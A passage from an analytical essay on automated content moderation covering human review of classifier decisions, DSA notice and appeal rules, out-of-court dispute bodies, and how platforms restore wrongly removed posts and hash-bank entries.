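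For moderation, this suggests showing reviewers the thread, the account history and similar past cases, but hiding the software's score until they have decided. The software can then show its result and send the case to a second reviewer if it differs from the first reviewer's decision. The platform should repeat the comparison as its staff gain experience, since a display that helps beginners may mislead experts.

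### Green's and Huq's objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. People defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Yet the promise of oversight makes a risky system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool fails, front-line staff take the blame instead of the officials who chose it and the vendors who sold it.

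Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review before adoption. Like an agency, a platform can make the mistake of treating human review of every suspension as enough to justify letting a classifier suspend accounts in the first place.

Deference is not inevitable, since the Snapchat moderators resisted planted errors and a change of display made a large difference in the German experiment. But this only partly answers Green, who objects to relying on untested oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price reply instead that people serve purposes besides accuracy. For example, a reviewer who catches few errors may still give a user a proper explanation. Green's remedy is also harder to apply to platforms, because a social network with billions of posts cannot go back to making decisions by hand,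 as a benefits office can, and no public body approves its classifiers in advance.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether there should be a general right to have a person decide. He concludes that such a right cannot be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, individual treatment, or effects on the rest of society. Human judgment is often inaccurate and opaque too, and people can take part in a process or receive reasons without a human decision-maker. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would address due process, privacy and discrimination.

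In Meta's early tests, newer AI systems made fewer mistakes than its review teams, which supports Huq on accuracy. But people can still improve a system that is more accurate than they are overall. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. When several people decided the cases in which the AI was least confident by majority vote, total accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when they could see the evidence the AI had found.

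Other replies to Huq do not depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019, mainly about criminal justice, that people who judge others should be open to judgment too, which a machine cannot be. This argument carries some weight when a platform closes an account that supports a family, and very little when it deletes spam. Calibration also describes only how a system performs across many cases, so a well-calibrated system may miss a user's good reason for an exception if nobody has yet written that reason into the rule or the training data. A person can recognise it the first time it appears.

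On the evidence so far, a right to a tested system would protect most users better than a right to 18 seconds of human review. Serious restrictions would still need a human appeal, because the user has the most to lose and unusual facts are most likely to matter.

### AI as the second reviewer

A second AI can check more cases than people can, but it can catch only the mistakes it does not share with the first. Suppose the first AI wrongly removes 100 posts. If the second AI's errors are unrelated to the first's and it catches 80% of the mistakes, 20 posts stay down. If both misclassify the same 50 posts, perhaps because of unfamiliar slang, and the second catches 80% of the rest, 60 posts stay down.

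Buying the second model from another company does not guarantee independence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama label the themes in conversations about vaccines and health. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two models' labels matched each other at 0.62, but those of unaided people at only 0.47 and 0.44. Some of that gap may reflect disagreement among the people themselves, and both models are now old.

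The second model should not receive the first verdict either. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers asked language models to compare two summaries that the same model had written. Labelling one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older technique's shifted 51% of the verdicts from one judge, Gemma, and 29% from another, Qwen, towards the answer the labels favoured. A "removed for hate speech" note on an appeal file could have a similar effect.

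A second reviewer is most useful when they find new information. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, built an AI system for a large e-commerce platform where senior reviewers re-examine sellers' appeals that junior reviewers have rejected. The system retrieves similar past cases, lists the checks that settled them, and looks for matching evidence in the new file. If vital evidence is missing, such as an original invoice, the system requests it instead of deciding without it.

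In one of the study's cases, a customer received food three months past its expiry date. The first review checked only the customer's complaint and ruled against the seller. Later reviews examined purchase orders, stock records, the warehouse and the supplier, and found one defective sale and 4,523 compliant ones. The seller won after 107 days. A second AI that only reread the complaint would probably have repeated the first decision.

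Of the study's 27 test cases, 19 ended in the seller's favour. These successful appeals took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, against 2.00 for the rest. This fits the idea that reversing a wrong decision takes more work than confirming it, but the sample is small. The figures also do not prove that extra steps cause appeals to succeed, since a senior reviewer who overrules a colleague has good reason to record more steps. In one place, the paper labels the counts as the system's steps, so they may not measure human work directly.

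The full system matched the senior reviewers' decisions in 23 of 24 cases (95.8%), compared with 17 (70.8%) for a language model on its own, a difference of only six cases. During four weeks of live use, the system matched the senior reviewers in 132 of 136 cases, or 97.1%, though the paper elsewhere gives 96.3%. The system approved 47 appeals, and the senior reviewers approved all of them too. With so few approvals, the long-run rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 6%.

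The same approach could work for social media users, although they rarely have invoices. Software could ask the charity for a link to its website, or ask a user who posted a slur whether they were quoting someone.

AI can also help choose which cases people review. In *Venire*, Koshy (2024) trained a model to predict which cases a team of moderators would disagree on, so that a panel could decide them. Moderators who tried it resolved difficult cases more confidently. But confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since the people in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also felt more confident after seeing a model's suggestions.

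A cautious platform could let the second AI restore posts by itself in low-risk categories and send every other appeal to a person. If both systems wrongly agreed that a post should be removed, a person would still review the user's appeal.

### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

Platforms may be tempted to cite a high agreement rate between reviewers and software as evidence that both work well. If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, the rate is

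agreement = 1 − (software's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch).

Three very different teams can therefore report the same 98%.

| Software's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Agreement | Errors left per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| 4% | 50% | 98% | 200 |
| 10% | 20% | 98% | 800 |

Reviewers can also agree with software more often without the software getting any better. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with 410 participants, five people labelled each conversation extract. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when participants had not seen them, and 81–87% of the same labels when they had. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, so a second or third reviewer who sees the same suggestion adds little assurance.

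### The inserted-error test

To find out whether reviewers are rubber-stamping, a platform can slip known machine errors into their queue and count how many they catch:

1. Experts who have not seen the software's verdict judge a set of past decisions. The platform keeps those that they agree were wrong.
2. Staff mix these errors in among live cases over several weeks, in the same format and with the software's original verdict. The reviewers' answers do not affect any user.
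3. A comparable group of reviewers judges the same cases without the verdict.
4. Staff also insert machine decisions that the experts confirmed as correct, because someone who overturned everything would catch every error.

Suppose a platform inserts 200 wrongful removals and gets these invented results.

| What the software got wrong | Inserted | Caught with the verdict shown | Caught with the verdict hidden |
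|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the words or picture | 60 | 51 (85%) | 56 (93%) |
| Missed the context, such as a quotation | 80 | 44 (55%) | 64 (80%) |
| Missed an exception to the rule | 60 | 21 (35%) | 40 (67%) |
| All | 200 | 116 (58%) | 160 (80%) |

The reviewers caught 58% of the errors, with a margin of about seven percentage points, so they are not approving everything blindly. They still let 84 wrongful removals stand. About 40 of these seem to be hard cases, since the other group missed that many without seeing a verdict. Deference to the verdict probably explains the remaining 44, almost all of which involve context or exceptions, and hiding the verdict should help with those. For the hard cases, reviewers need training, more time or a clearer rule.

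Suppose the platform also inserted 1,000 correct decisions, and the reviewers wrongly overturned 30 of them with the verdict shown and 40 with it hidden. With the verdict hidden, reviewers would then catch 22 more of every 100 errors but wrongly overturn one more of every 100 correct decisions. Correct decisions are far more common than errors in a real queue, so the platform should weight both figures by its actual mix of cases.

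The test works only if the inserted errors resemble real ones. Successful appeals are an easy source, but some of the errors should come from random samples, which also contain mistakes that nobody contested. Reviewers may recognise test cases if the posts refer to past events. It is fair to tell reviewers that the test exists, but not which cases belong to it. Knowing about the test may make them more careful at first, which is a reason to run it continuously.

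Managers should use the results to judge the review process, not individual reviewers. If 25 reviewers share 200 inserted errors, each sees eight, and the difference between catching three and catching six may be luck. Punishing low scores would also teach reviewers to overturn more decisions, including correct ones.

If reviewers still miss most errors of one kind after the platform has hidden the software's verdict from them and given them more time, their approval is not a real safeguard in those cases. The platform should then raise the threshold for automatic removal in that category, or use a milder restriction until it has better reviewers or better software.

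## Giving notice and hearing appeals

Human reviewers can only help users whose complaints reach them. If software mistakes a charity's post about safe drug dosage for a dealer's advert and removes it, the charity has to learn of the removal, understand the reason, find the complaint form, explain the mistake and get an answer from someone who has read the explanation. If the platform still refuses to restore the post, the charity needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company. The DSA covers all these steps, but users still get stuck at each of them.

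### The notice

Besides the rule and any use of automation, a statement of reasons under the DSA must set out what the platform restricted, where and for how long, the facts behind the decision, and how to contest it. The platform can skip the notice if it has no contact details for the user, or if the material is deceptive bulk advertising. A useful notice to the charity might read:

> On 3 March our software removed your post "Safer dosing" in all countries because it classified the post as an offer to sell drugs. No person has reviewed it. Our rule allows information that reduces the harm of drug use. If that describes your post, you can tell us why by 3 September and attach anything that helps.

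Naming the exception matters most here, because it tells the charity which argument could win.

Some users get no notice at all, as when X hid Danny Mekić's account from search. People who report posts may also never be told what the platform decided. *Rights without reach* describes a test by HateAid, a German organisation that supports people targeted by online abuse. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that its lawyers considered illegal. YouTube acknowledged every report but sent no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. TikTok and X confirmed receipt without a reference number, so someone who had filed several reports could not prove which one the platform had ignored.

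Software can write a good notice. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that explaining removals was associated with fewer later removals. They also found that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so communities that explain removals may differ in other ways.

### A banned Instagram account

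The DSA requires platforms to accept complaints for at least six months from the day they inform the user of a decision. That is plenty of time for users who can reach the complaint form, but banned users often can't because they have to log in to use it.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the Board's first decision about a permanent ban. In 2025 Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Meta examined these posts together only after she complained to employees she knew. When they first passed on her complaint, the company removed the post with the slur and gave the account a strike. It identified the threats and banned the account only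 after a second complaint. Meta also referred to the Board two other posts that it had removed soon after they appeared. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple photographed in an apparent sex act.

The Board upheld the ban and all five removals. It considered the threats credible and saw no public interest in leaving them up. The account holder had also ignored many warnings. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. On Instagram, however, these restrictions only stop a user from broadcasting live, and Meta had no penalty between them and a permanent ban. The Board suggested suspending a user's ability to post for a fixed period, which would match the offence better.

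It mainly criticised the delay, which it thought had hurt both sides. The journalist remained exposed to the threats, and a victim without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. The account holder might have changed his behaviour if Meta had responded to each violation when it happened, though this argument is weaker because he had already ignored so many penalties.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, largely from other users who had lost accounts. Many wrote that they could not appeal, had never received an explanation or could not download their own content. Others said their appeals were rejected within moments. Some opened a new account just to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes support by chat or email, and still got no meaningful help. Some then lost the new account too, for evading the ban. A support chat that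 cannot reopen a case is an extra step that offers no remedy, whether a chatbot or a person answers. The Board thinks Meta's AI assistants could help explain the rules if their answers match the actual policies.

These commenters selected themselves, and the Board calls their accounts anecdotal. But Meta's own figures lend some support to one recurring grievance, that the company banned people over child sexual exploitation material they never posted. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) records 55,618 complaints in the first half of that year about posts removed under the child exploitation policy, and 25,689 restorations, or 46%. The figures concern posts, so they do not show how many account bans were wrong.

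Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, but it set out principles for the whole industry. Users who lose an account should still be able to see the reasons and appeal. They should be able to explain themselves in writing, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire". The Board does not consider an appeal effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. It wants companies to use AI to make reviews more accurate and to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

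A platform that adopts this last principle has to decide what counts as an edge case. If the software decides, a person will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. It would be safer for a person to review every appeal against a permanent ban where the account is long established or the user's explanation raises an exception, along with a random sample of the appeals the software classifies as clear. The notice should also link to an appeal form that users can fill in without logging in.

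### Room to explain, and a reasoned answer

The DSA requires a complaint system that lets users submit precise and substantiated complaints. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals made it difficult for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its tools. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta on reporting and complaints legally binding, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out.

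A written explanation can give the second reviewer information the first lacked, such as a charity's registration number. But a very fast reply makes users suspect that nobody read the explanation. In early 2025, Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint. That does not prove that software made the decisions, since a moderator may need only seconds to review a case after it has waited in the queue. HateAid observed that in 2024 TikTok answered 76% of its complaints after exactly 30 minutes, and suspects that TikTok used automated decisions without disclosing them. HateAid may be right, but sending out human decisions in half-hourly batches would produce the same timing. Because outsiders cannot tell which happened, the platform should state in its answer whether a person made the decision and keep a log as proof.

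Article 20 also entitles the complainant to a reasoned decision. "We reviewed your post and it breaks our rules" gives no reason. If the charity writes that its post is health advice, a reasoned decision has to address that claim, for example by pointing out that the post also lists a price and a phone number.

### How many complaints succeed

Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's later count, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, uses very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes.

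Reversal rates vary widely between services. TikTok reversed 46.2% of decisions and YouTube 9.6%, while the shopping services SHEIN and Google Shopping reversed more than 90%. The combined rate of 39.1% is therefore a poor guide to decisions about speech in particular. Excluding TikTok lowers it to 35.5%, and also excluding Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon lowers it to about 29%. Maynard's rate leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search because the service didn't report their outcomes.

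Facebook's report for early 2025 shows how much a single rate can hide even within one service.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Decisions changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts, all policies | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% |
| Posts removed for nudity or sexual activity | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% |
| Posts removed under the rules on restricted goods, such as drugs | 215,271 | 84,162 | 39% |
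| Posts removed as hateful conduct | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% |
| Posts demoted after a fact-check | 207,579 | 9,303 | 4% |
| Disabled accounts | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 23% |
| Reported posts that Facebook left up | 1,942,363 | 190,252 | 10% |

The shares are approximate because Meta counts some restorations that followed complaints from an earlier period. Still, a Facebook user who complained about a removed post was more than three times as likely to succeed as one who wanted somebody else's post taken down. If more users complained about other people's posts, the platform's overall reversal rate would fall even if the quality of its decisions stayed the same. A reversal rate also differs from an error rate because it leaves out everyone who did not complain.

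TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. For nearly all these users, a complaint is the first chance to reach a person. Apple reversed its decision in only 8 of 370 App Store account appeals, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*.

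Comparisons between companies remain rough, even though the EU standardised the reports in July 2025. Platforms and regulators were still discussing data quality and inconsistent reporting at a meeting on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### Complaints about posts left up

HateAid tested only this kind of complaint. After platforms refused to remove posts, it filed 134 complaints where the platforms allowed them. YouTube offered no way to complain about decisions on reported comments, and X offered none for rejected reports under its own terms. The success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. At Facebook it fell from 37.5% to 6%, although HateAid elsewhere describes all its 2025 complaints to Meta as unsuccessful. Both Meta platforms answered much faster in 2025, but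 complaints succeeded less often.

HateAid does not present its results as representative, and the 134 complaints are spread over five platforms and two years, so each group is small. Facebook's own figures show better results for complaints on legal grounds. In early 2025, people who had reported content made 6,296 such complaints, after which Facebook removed 2,687 items (43%). But these complaints include copyright and trade mark claims, which may be easier to settle than disputes over insults or incitement.

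Complicated forms discourage people from reporting. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of the platform's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal, though only the second route brings the full protections for legal notices. People also misunderstand what a complaint form is for. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers 153 appeals by people who had reported content on Tumblr, a blogging service, and 144 of these did not contest an earlier decision. Putting the complaint button inside the message that announces a decision, with the case number already filled in, would prevent much of this confusion.

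### Users who complain too often

To protect platforms from misuse of the complaint process, Article 23 of the DSA requires them to stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period. Maynard counted 1,654,304 such suspensions in late 2025, including 1,516,915 by YouTube. Across all platforms, there were only 438 suspensions for filing unfounded reports.

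YouTube decided about seven million complaints in the same period, so it imposed one suspension for every 4.6 complaints. That rate is hard to reconcile with a penalty meant for frequent abuse. YouTube may be counting each blocked complaint as a suspension, a great many people may be sending it several hopeless complaints each, or it may be suspending people too readily. Its low reversal rate fits either of the last two explanations, since a platform that wrongly rejects complaints will also wrongly classify persistent complainants as abusers. Before suspending someone, a platform should have a person check whether the earlier complaints really were hopeless.

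### Review outside the platform

A user can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body without first complaining to the platform. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays little or nothing. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that nine bodies in eight member states are certified. In late 2025, users of very large platforms filed 14,989 of these disputes, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided.

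One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. The centre needs the disputed material to check whether a platform followed its own rules, but the platform often does not send it.

| Dispute | Within the Centre's remit | Decided after seeing the content | Share of those decided against the platform |
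|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported post left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Users sent the Centre over 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions. A default ruling does not establish whether the suspension was right, and the platform can ignore it.

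The Centre blames a lack of cooperation. Platforms have told it that they could not find the content, or have sent only the text of the user's profile. But its procedure is also poorly suited to many suspensions. It asks for the last post that broke the rules, but most of these suspensions rested on account policies, such as those on false identity, so there may be no single post to send. In these cases, platforms and dispute bodies need to agree on different evidence for platforms to send, perhaps the record of strikes and the signals that led to the suspension.

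Default rulings also help explain why platforms seem to lose so many out-of-court disputes. Maynard found that 85.5% of decided disputes went against them, and suggested that either the strongest cases get that far or platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. At the Appeals Centre, users won 88% of cases with default rulings included, but 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. User Rights, a body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it examined on the substance. Platforms still lose most disputes that somebody examines, although people who take a dispute this far probably have better cases than most.

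Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. Eder and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, report that disputed content ended up as User Rights had recommended nearly 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts reported by three anti-hate and media organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

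Hughes (2026) defends non-binding rulings in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Hughes runs the Appeals Centre and argues that its decisions make platforms reconsider individual cases and show regulators recurring faults. Some evidence supports both claims. TikTok lifted a strike from a Romanian user's record after the Centre found that the post was not hate speech. At User Rights, platforms settled 35.8% of completed cases early by correcting their decisions after seeing the complaint. Regulators can also learn from the Centre's disagreement with platforms on 70% of the hate speech reports it reviewed. None of this helps a banned user whose platform sends no file and ignores the default ruling. A stronger rule would require the platform to restore the account until it produced the evidence, with an exception for credible threats to safety.

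The process is also slow. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. HateAid filed 50 cases with four bodies and received decisions in half of them. User Rights confirmed that the content was illegal in every case it closed. ADROIT in Malta decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR in Austria decided one of 14.

People facing the most serious accusations may find no outside reviewer. The Appeals Centre does not accept disputes about child abuse material or hacked accounts, which were two of the main subjects in the comments to the Oversight Board. Under its charter, the Board cannot hear users' appeals about disabled accounts. These users have to find another dispute body that accepts their case or go to court.

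### Whether a better appeal feels fairer

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several designs for appealing automated decisions in an online experiment published in 2020. None of the designs made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal did, or gave them a greater sense of control. Participants who wrote appeals disputed the decision itself, but they also raised objections that no appeal form can settle, to the use of software to judge speech and to the inconsistency of the system as a whole.

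In a 2022 experiment, Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it.

Both experiments measured perceptions, not whether appeals correct mistakes. The charity would benefit from getting its post back even if it still distrusted the platform. The results are evidence against judging an appeal system by user satisfaction, which mainly reflects whether the user won. Vaccaro and other colleagues later held workshops with people from communities that had suffered from poor moderation. Participants asked for better communication, more compassion and a say in how platforms make decisions. A platform can meet the first two requests by changing its notices and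 replies, but to meet the third it would have to involve users before it settles the rules.

### The people who never appeal

The most serious objection to relying on appeals is that they help only those who persist. The share of wrongful restrictions that appeals correct is

share notified × share of those who complain × share of those who win.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of wrongly restricted users receive a notice, 20% of those complain and 70% of the complaints succeed. Appeals then correct 12.6% of the mistakes. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 18%, while doubling the number of users who complain would raise it to 25.2% without any improvement in review. The share of mistakes corrected can't exceed the lowest of the three rates, which for most platforms is probably the share of notified users who complain.

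Facebook's figures suggest that the users who appeal are not always those with the strongest cases. In early 2025, users appealed roughly 14% of removals for nudity or sexual activity, and 55% of those appeals succeeded. They appealed about 21% of removals for hateful conduct, and 12% succeeded. Part of the difference in success rates may come from reviewers repeating the original mistake. The Appeals Centre disagreed with 35 of the 77 hate speech removals it could examine, though people who pursue an appeal that far are not typical.

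Persistence also takes skills and time that many users lack. HateAid had lawyers, kept records, and pursued complaints and many out-of-court cases, yet platforms removed only 57% of the posts it reported. Someone complaining alone, in a second language or while dealing with threats, would probably give up sooner. The journalist in the Instagram case got action because she knew people at Meta.

Defenders of appeals can reply that one persistent user may help many others. A successful complaint can expose a faulty rule or a bad entry in a hash bank, as long as the platform looks for the cause of the mistake. The DSA also lets users authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, which can reduce the work for individuals. Sampling can catch some mistakes that nobody contested, especially if the platform gives extra weight to the languages and groups from which it receives few complaints.

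## Restoring wrongly removed content and accounts

After a user wins an appeal, the platform still has to undo what its software did. Suppose a reviewer accepts that a charity's post about safe drug dosage was health advice. If the platform permanently deleted the post before the charity appealed, it has nothing to restore. If it kept only the text, the charity loses the readers' questions and its own answers, and every link to the post stays broken.

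### What to keep

A platform should hide a removed item instead of deleting it, and keep its web address, original date, comments and audience settings. When it removes an account, it should also keep the followers, messages, group roles and advertising settings. An owner who can upload old photographs again still cannot rebuild a list of 5,000 followers from memory.

The platform also needs a record of each decision, including the version of the rule applied, the model and threshold used, any matching entry in a hash bank, and any reviewer who took part. If a model later turns out to be faulty, staff can use these records to find its other decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

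The record of every penalty should link to its cause, so that staff can trace a suspension to a strike and the strike to a removal. Otherwise, staff who restore a post cannot tell which penalties to cancel.

### How long to keep it

| Law | What it covers | Period | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist Content Regulation (EU), Article 6 | Content removed under an official order or required measures, with related data | Six months, or longer if an authority or court asks | Removal |
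| DSA, Article 20 | The right to complain, with no express duty to keep the content | At least six months | Notice to the user |
| US law on reports of child abuse material | The contents of a company's report | One year | The report |
| GDPR | Personal data in general | No longer than the purpose requires | No fixed date |

The European Union's Terrorist Content Regulation provides for restoring material as well as removing it. Services must preserve removed material that may be needed for complaints, court cases or terrorism investigations. If a removal order comes from another member state, the authority in the service's home country can examine it. The user whose content was removed has 48 hours after receiving the relevant information to request this. If the authority finds that the order breaks the regulation or violates fundamental rights, the service must restore the content immediately,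 though it may still remove it under its own terms.

A user who learns of the removal late has less than six months before the storage period ends. An authority can forbid the service for six weeks from telling the user about an order, and then for six more. A user who hears of it after 12 weeks has about 14 weeks left. The period can be extended only for ongoing review proceedings and only if an authority or court requests it, so a user who sues should immediately ask the court to request an extension.

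Few removals fall under these storage rules. Six member states had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, according to a European Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor. The regulation does not require platforms to keep copies of posts they remove purely under their own terms.

An appeal is a legitimate reason to keep a copy of removed content for a limited time, even though the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, and a user who needs the data for a legal claim can ask the company to restrict its use instead of deleting it. The decision is harder when someone else appears in the post and wants it deleted, because the platform then has to weigh that person's privacy against the uploader's appeal.

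The Terrorist Content Regulation is a sensible model for all hidden copies. Under it, staff may open the copies only for the purposes that justified keeping them, and the service must store them securely. A platform should also set each copy to be deleted automatically a few weeks after the time to complain expires, and postpone deletion while any complaint, outside dispute or court case is open. It should start counting when it notifies the user, since a user who doesn't know about a removal cannot appeal it.

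### The restoration sequence

If the charity's post included a dosage chart, one wrong removal could have affected eight things:

1. **The item.** The post returns at its old address, with its comments and settings.
2. **The strike.** The platform deletes the violation from the charity's record.
3. **Later penalties.** Any suspension or loss of features that depended on the strike ends.
4. **Linked accounts.** If the platform also disabled the charity's fundraising account, that account returns too.
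5. **The hash bank.** Staff remove the chart's fingerprint, so that the software stops looking for it.
6. **Identical copies.** Other people who posted the chart get their posts back, whether or not they appealed.
7. **Shared databases.** The platform tells any company that received the fingerprint to delete it.
8. **Training labels.** Staff relabel the chart as permitted, so that the next model does not learn from the mistake.

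Staff should pause the bank entry before doing anything else, even though the list starts with what the user notices first. Some systems check old posts as well as new uploads against the bank, so the software could remove the chart again minutes after staff restore it.

To cancel the penalties caused by a mistaken strike, a platform has to replay the account's history without that strike, not just subtract one from the total. Suppose a platform suspends users for seven days at the third strike and 30 days at the fourth. A user receives one strike each month from January to April, and the January strike was a mistake. The user was suspended for seven days in March and is now ten days into the 30-day suspension. Without the January strike, the user would not have been suspended in March and would have been suspended for only seven days in April, so the platform should end the current suspension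 at once.

Linked accounts also need this treatment. In the Instagram case of June 2026, Meta disabled the account holder's other accounts along with the main one, so a wrongful ban could also take down linked accounts. A user who opened a new account during a wrongful ban may have been penalized for evading it, and the platform should remove that penalty too.

A platform can restore every copy of the dosage chart automatically if the chart itself is harmless. If the caption determines whether a copy breaks the rule, someone has to judge each copy separately. In a case about footage of a political assassination in Mexico, Meta had put one version of the video in a bank that removed matches. The Oversight Board records that Meta's experts nevertheless left up two matching posts for their news value. One of them had a caption reporting a governor's condemnation of the murder.

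### The Colombian police cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how a platform can grant appeals without correcting the mistake that led to them. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Its Spanish caption gave the force a new name, which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

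In January 2022 Meta's software removed a comment that had been up for 16 months because it matched an image in a bank of images relating to criminal organisations. By then the comment had three views and no reports. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, but this time under its rule against violence and incitement. Meta later acknowledged that both decisions were wrong.

The mistake began when a human reviewer added the cartoon to the bank. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this type of bank, so either the check failed or both reviewers misjudged the cartoon. The software then removed the cartoon wherever it found it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 (98%) won because reviewers found nothing wrong with the cartoon, but the user in the Board's case lost.

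Meta's system for detecting banked images with many successful appeals alerted the engineering team at around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta then restored the comment and the remaining copies, and reversed the strikes and feature limits that had come with the removals. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, but the Board considered it significant even for a company of Meta's size.

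The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images whose removals are often overturned on appeal, limit how long this takes, and publish error rates for its banks. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, provided that these make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. Staff can also move a permitted image into an "ignore" bank, which protects it from future removal. Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that they would be incomplete because other parts of the system may catch a bank's mistakes. That concern justifies publishing an explanation with the figures rather than withholding them, and in this case the later steps also failed.

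Meta (2023) marked the first recommendation complete that November but did not disclose how many successful appeals trigger a review. The time limit took longer. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta said that it now pauses enforcement when a banked image produces an unusually high number of matches. If staff miss the deadline for reviewing the image, the pause becomes permanent. This is a much better default than an alert that people can ignore. But the trigger Meta describes is the number of matches, so there should be a separate trigger based on successful appeals for images that only a few protesters share, which might never produce enough matches.

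### When appeals should reopen a bank entry

A simple calculation shows how few appeals are needed. Suppose 1 in 100 bank entries is wrong. If an entry is right, users win 10% of appeals because reviewers sometimes make mistakes. If it is wrong, they win 90%. After k successful and m failed appeals, the odds that the entry is wrong are

(1/99) × (0.9/0.1)^k × (0.1/0.9)^m.

Each success multiplies the odds by nine and each failure divides them by nine, so only the difference between successes and failures matters.

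| Successes minus failures | Chance the entry is wrong, if 1 in 100 entries is | Chance the entry is wrong, if 1 in 1,000 entries is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 42% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 87% |

For the cartoon, the difference was 205.

The platform should pause an entry when leaving it active would do more expected harm than pausing it. If a wrongful removal and a miss are equally harmful, that point comes when the entry is more likely wrong than right, which in the middle column takes three more successful appeals than failed ones. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, as with some intimate images, the chance of an error has to exceed about 95%, which takes a margin of four. A reasonable rule is therefore to pause an ordinary entry at a margin of three and have an expert review it within a day or two. For known child abuse images, a specialist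 should review the entry immediately, and the software should keep blocking in the meantime.

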